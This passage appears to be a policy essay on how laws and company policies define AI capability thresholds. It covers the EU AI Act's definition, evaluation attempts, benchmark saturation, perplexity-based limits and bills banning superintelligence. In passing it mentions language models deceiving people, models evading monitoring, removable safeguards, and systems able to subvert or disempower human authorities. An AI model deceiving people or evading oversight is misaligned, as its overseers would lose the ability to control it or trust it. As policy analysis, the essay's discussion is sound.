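
| System | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that forecasts sales from last year's average | Arguably covers, as a statistical approach | Does not cover |
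| Expert system that applies doctors' written knowledge to diagnose patients | Covers | Covers |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Covers | Covers |
| Device that computes with living nerve cells and learns a task | Probably does not cover: the cells are not "software" | Covers, if it infers how to generate its outputs |

The new definition depends heavily on the word "infers". Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The guidelines also exclude some established uses of simple regression, a method that fits a line or curve to data. But a neural network is also fitted to data, on a much larger scale, and the Act does not specify where inference starts.

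Part of the old list survives in recital 12, which names machine learning and logic-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. A company using a different technique could argue that the definition does not cover its system. The argument is weak because the recital does not claim to be complete, but the EU Court of Justice has used a recital to narrow a list before, in its 2018 ruling on gene editing.

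Fixing this definition was easier than fixing those in cloning and GMO law. It took two years and eight months from the proposal to the political agreement, and nobody had to comply with the faulty version in the meantime. California has since adopted similar functional wording in SB 53.

### Forecasting an ability before training

A ban on creating a dangerous model has to bind the developer before the model exists, when nobody can test it. Drafters can therefore ban an ability only if someone can predict whether a model will have it.

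Developers can forecast a model's errors in predicting text much better than they can forecast its specific abilities. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that governments have relied on a link between scale and ability that weakens as developers turn to other methods, such as run-time reasoning.

A law that bans an AI ability can require developers to test at intervals during training and stop if a warning sign appears. This turns a ban on an outcome into a duty to check for it. The developer may still discover the prohibited ability only after creating it, just as an Australian scientist may learn only after growing an embryo model that it was legally an embryo.

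### How hard the evaluator tries

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task or because the evaluator set up the test poorly. Results depend on the instructions, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as better prompts and access to tools. Most of these techniques improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

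The number of attempts alone can change a legal classification. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts will probably fail a test that allows only one. With 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and with 100 attempts more than 99%. Whether it is "able" to do the task therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, which none of the capability clauses in the order, the Act or the bill specifies. The right number also differs between tasks. Someone looking for a flaw in software can try a thousand times and see immediately which attempt worked, whereas someone following a faulty recipe for a pathogen may not discover the fault for weeks.

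Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder still. If a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An evaluator would need about 3,000 straight failures to lower that upper limit to 0.1%.

Evaluators also test only one version of a model. Toh and Jain argue that testing a downloadable model provides little information about the versions other people will make from it, because they can remove its safeguards or give it tools. The phrase "could be easily modified" in the American order covers such versions, but an evaluator would have to try the modifications to know whether a model qualifies, and the order doesn't specify how much effort counts as "easily".

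### Benchmarks that models outgrow

A law could avoid much of this by naming a test and a score, but scores can rise faster than legislatures act. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for two other models.

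In October 2025, a legislator might have set the danger threshold at 20%, eight times the best score at the time. Thirteen months later, three models had crossed it. New York's RAISE Act will take effect after a similar delay, a little over a year after the governor signed it.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the law's aim. If 20% marks a real danger, the law should cover every model that reaches it, however many there are, which a compute threshold does not do. But if the legislature chose 20% to single out the most advanced developers, the law would soon cover too many of them.

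Tests eventually saturate, meaning that most new models score near the top and the results no longer distinguish them. The answers may also be in a model's training data, which inflates its score. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written at the governor's request after the veto of SB 1047. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to replace the metric as well as the number. That is a wider power than SB 53's annual review provides.

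### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies, and such a threshold can cover an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

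Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

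Because of the word "or", the threshold could apply on the basis of expected abilities as well as observed ones. Anthropic and METR could have argued for months about how much of the speed-up came from AI and whether current models had already passed the threshold, but it applied without an answer to either question. If the clause had covered only observed abilities, Anthropic would have had a reason to dispute the measurements.

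The clause worked where Anthropic wrote the rule, made the forecast and decided what followed. Outsiders could not check the forecast properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A statute would have to specify whose expectation counts. If the developer's own expectation counts, a developer can escape the rule by not thinking about the question. If the standard is what a reasonable expert would expect, as in the 2024 draft of SB 1047, a jury might have to choose between experts who disagree.

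### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models based partly on perplexity, which developers can measure during training (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

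Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better.

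Under OpenAI's proposal, laboratories would agree on a limit to AI capabilities and not pass it until they could show adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not propose a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty.

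Perplexity is a better proxy than compute in one respect, because it reflects gains from more efficient training. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller runs and monitor it during training, which they can rarely do with tests of ability, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' perplexity scores are difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a loss per token of 2.0 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while one that uses 200 longer tokens has a loss per token of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this part of the problem by giving both models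 a score of 0.5. The companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

A larger objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. In OpenAI's own figures, it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed it. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, which makes the measure more informative now than it was in 2025.

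In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published the losses of Anthropic's own models, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures behind the first drawback, which compare loss with Anthropic's score for overall ability.

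| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover and which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

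Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would fit the danger better, but they bring back the difficulties of testing, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. A workable combination might use loss to decide when a developer must pause and test, and the other measures to decide whether it may continue. The second and third objections would still apply to the use of loss.

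### What bills against superintelligence prohibit

Proposals to ban superintelligence depend most on a capability definition, because they would forbid anyone to create it. Gizmodo calls superintelligence "a nebulous term". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term in 2014, used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it described as systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

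The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 sets a much lower threshold. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative tests. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

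News reports described the first test differently. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) used the same verb. The difference is large, because researchers usually use the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that only matches people.

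Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify, since Claude Fable 5.2 equals or beats a professional on 41.3% of a varied set of freelance projects. The defence could reply that it falls short on the rest. The summary does not specify how broad a "broad range" must be, or whether "human" means an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive.

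In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill defines the systems it covers by the harm they can do, without comparing them with people. It covers a system that can seriously damage national security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition is closer to what the sponsors of both bills fear. In a statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders spoke of banning systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which is a separate question from how intelligent they are.

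The table applies the definitions to three imagined systems.

| Definition | Equals professionals at many jobs, but cannot threaten a government | Outperforms everyone at everything, and has always obeyed | Can disable a government's computers, but is poor at other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 public statement | Does not cover | Covers | Does not cover |
| US bill, first test | Arguably covers | Covers | Does not cover |
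| US bill, second test | Does not cover | Covers, if it could disempower humanity | Covers only if the attack could lead that far |
| British bill | Does not cover | Probably covers | Covers |

All of these rules would cover at least some obedient systems, because they are based on what a system could do rather than what it tends to do. That is defensible, since nobody can yet verify that a system will stay obedient, but it means better safety methods would not make a system legal.

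Inspectors would struggle to apply the British test and the second American one, because nobody may run the decisive experiment of letting a system try to overthrow the authorities. They would have to rely on simulations and on tests of narrower abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Embryo models pose the same problem, since nobody may place one in a womb to find out whether it can become a person.

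The American bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which gives inspectors something more concrete to look for. Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Evaluators can test for each of these today. But language models have been able to deceive people for years, so without a minimum level for deception, the ban would cover models that nobody considers close to superintelligence.

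A ban on superintelligence could also run into difficulty in a criminal court. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for offenders whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was too much. It contrasted this with laws under which a jury assesses what a defendant actually did. By that reasoning, the ban would be easier to defend when applied to a developer who had finished a system that experts could examine than to one who was still training it.

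Neither bill is likely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and British bills from individual members rarely become law. The American bill would create a federal department to write safety rules and examine developers' plans before work starts, and it would halt advanced development until those rules existed. The department could make the bill's definition usable by translating "match or exceed" into tests, scores and numbers of attempts, and revising them as models changed. After *Loper Bright*, those choices would be secure in court only if Congress had expressly given the department the power to make them.
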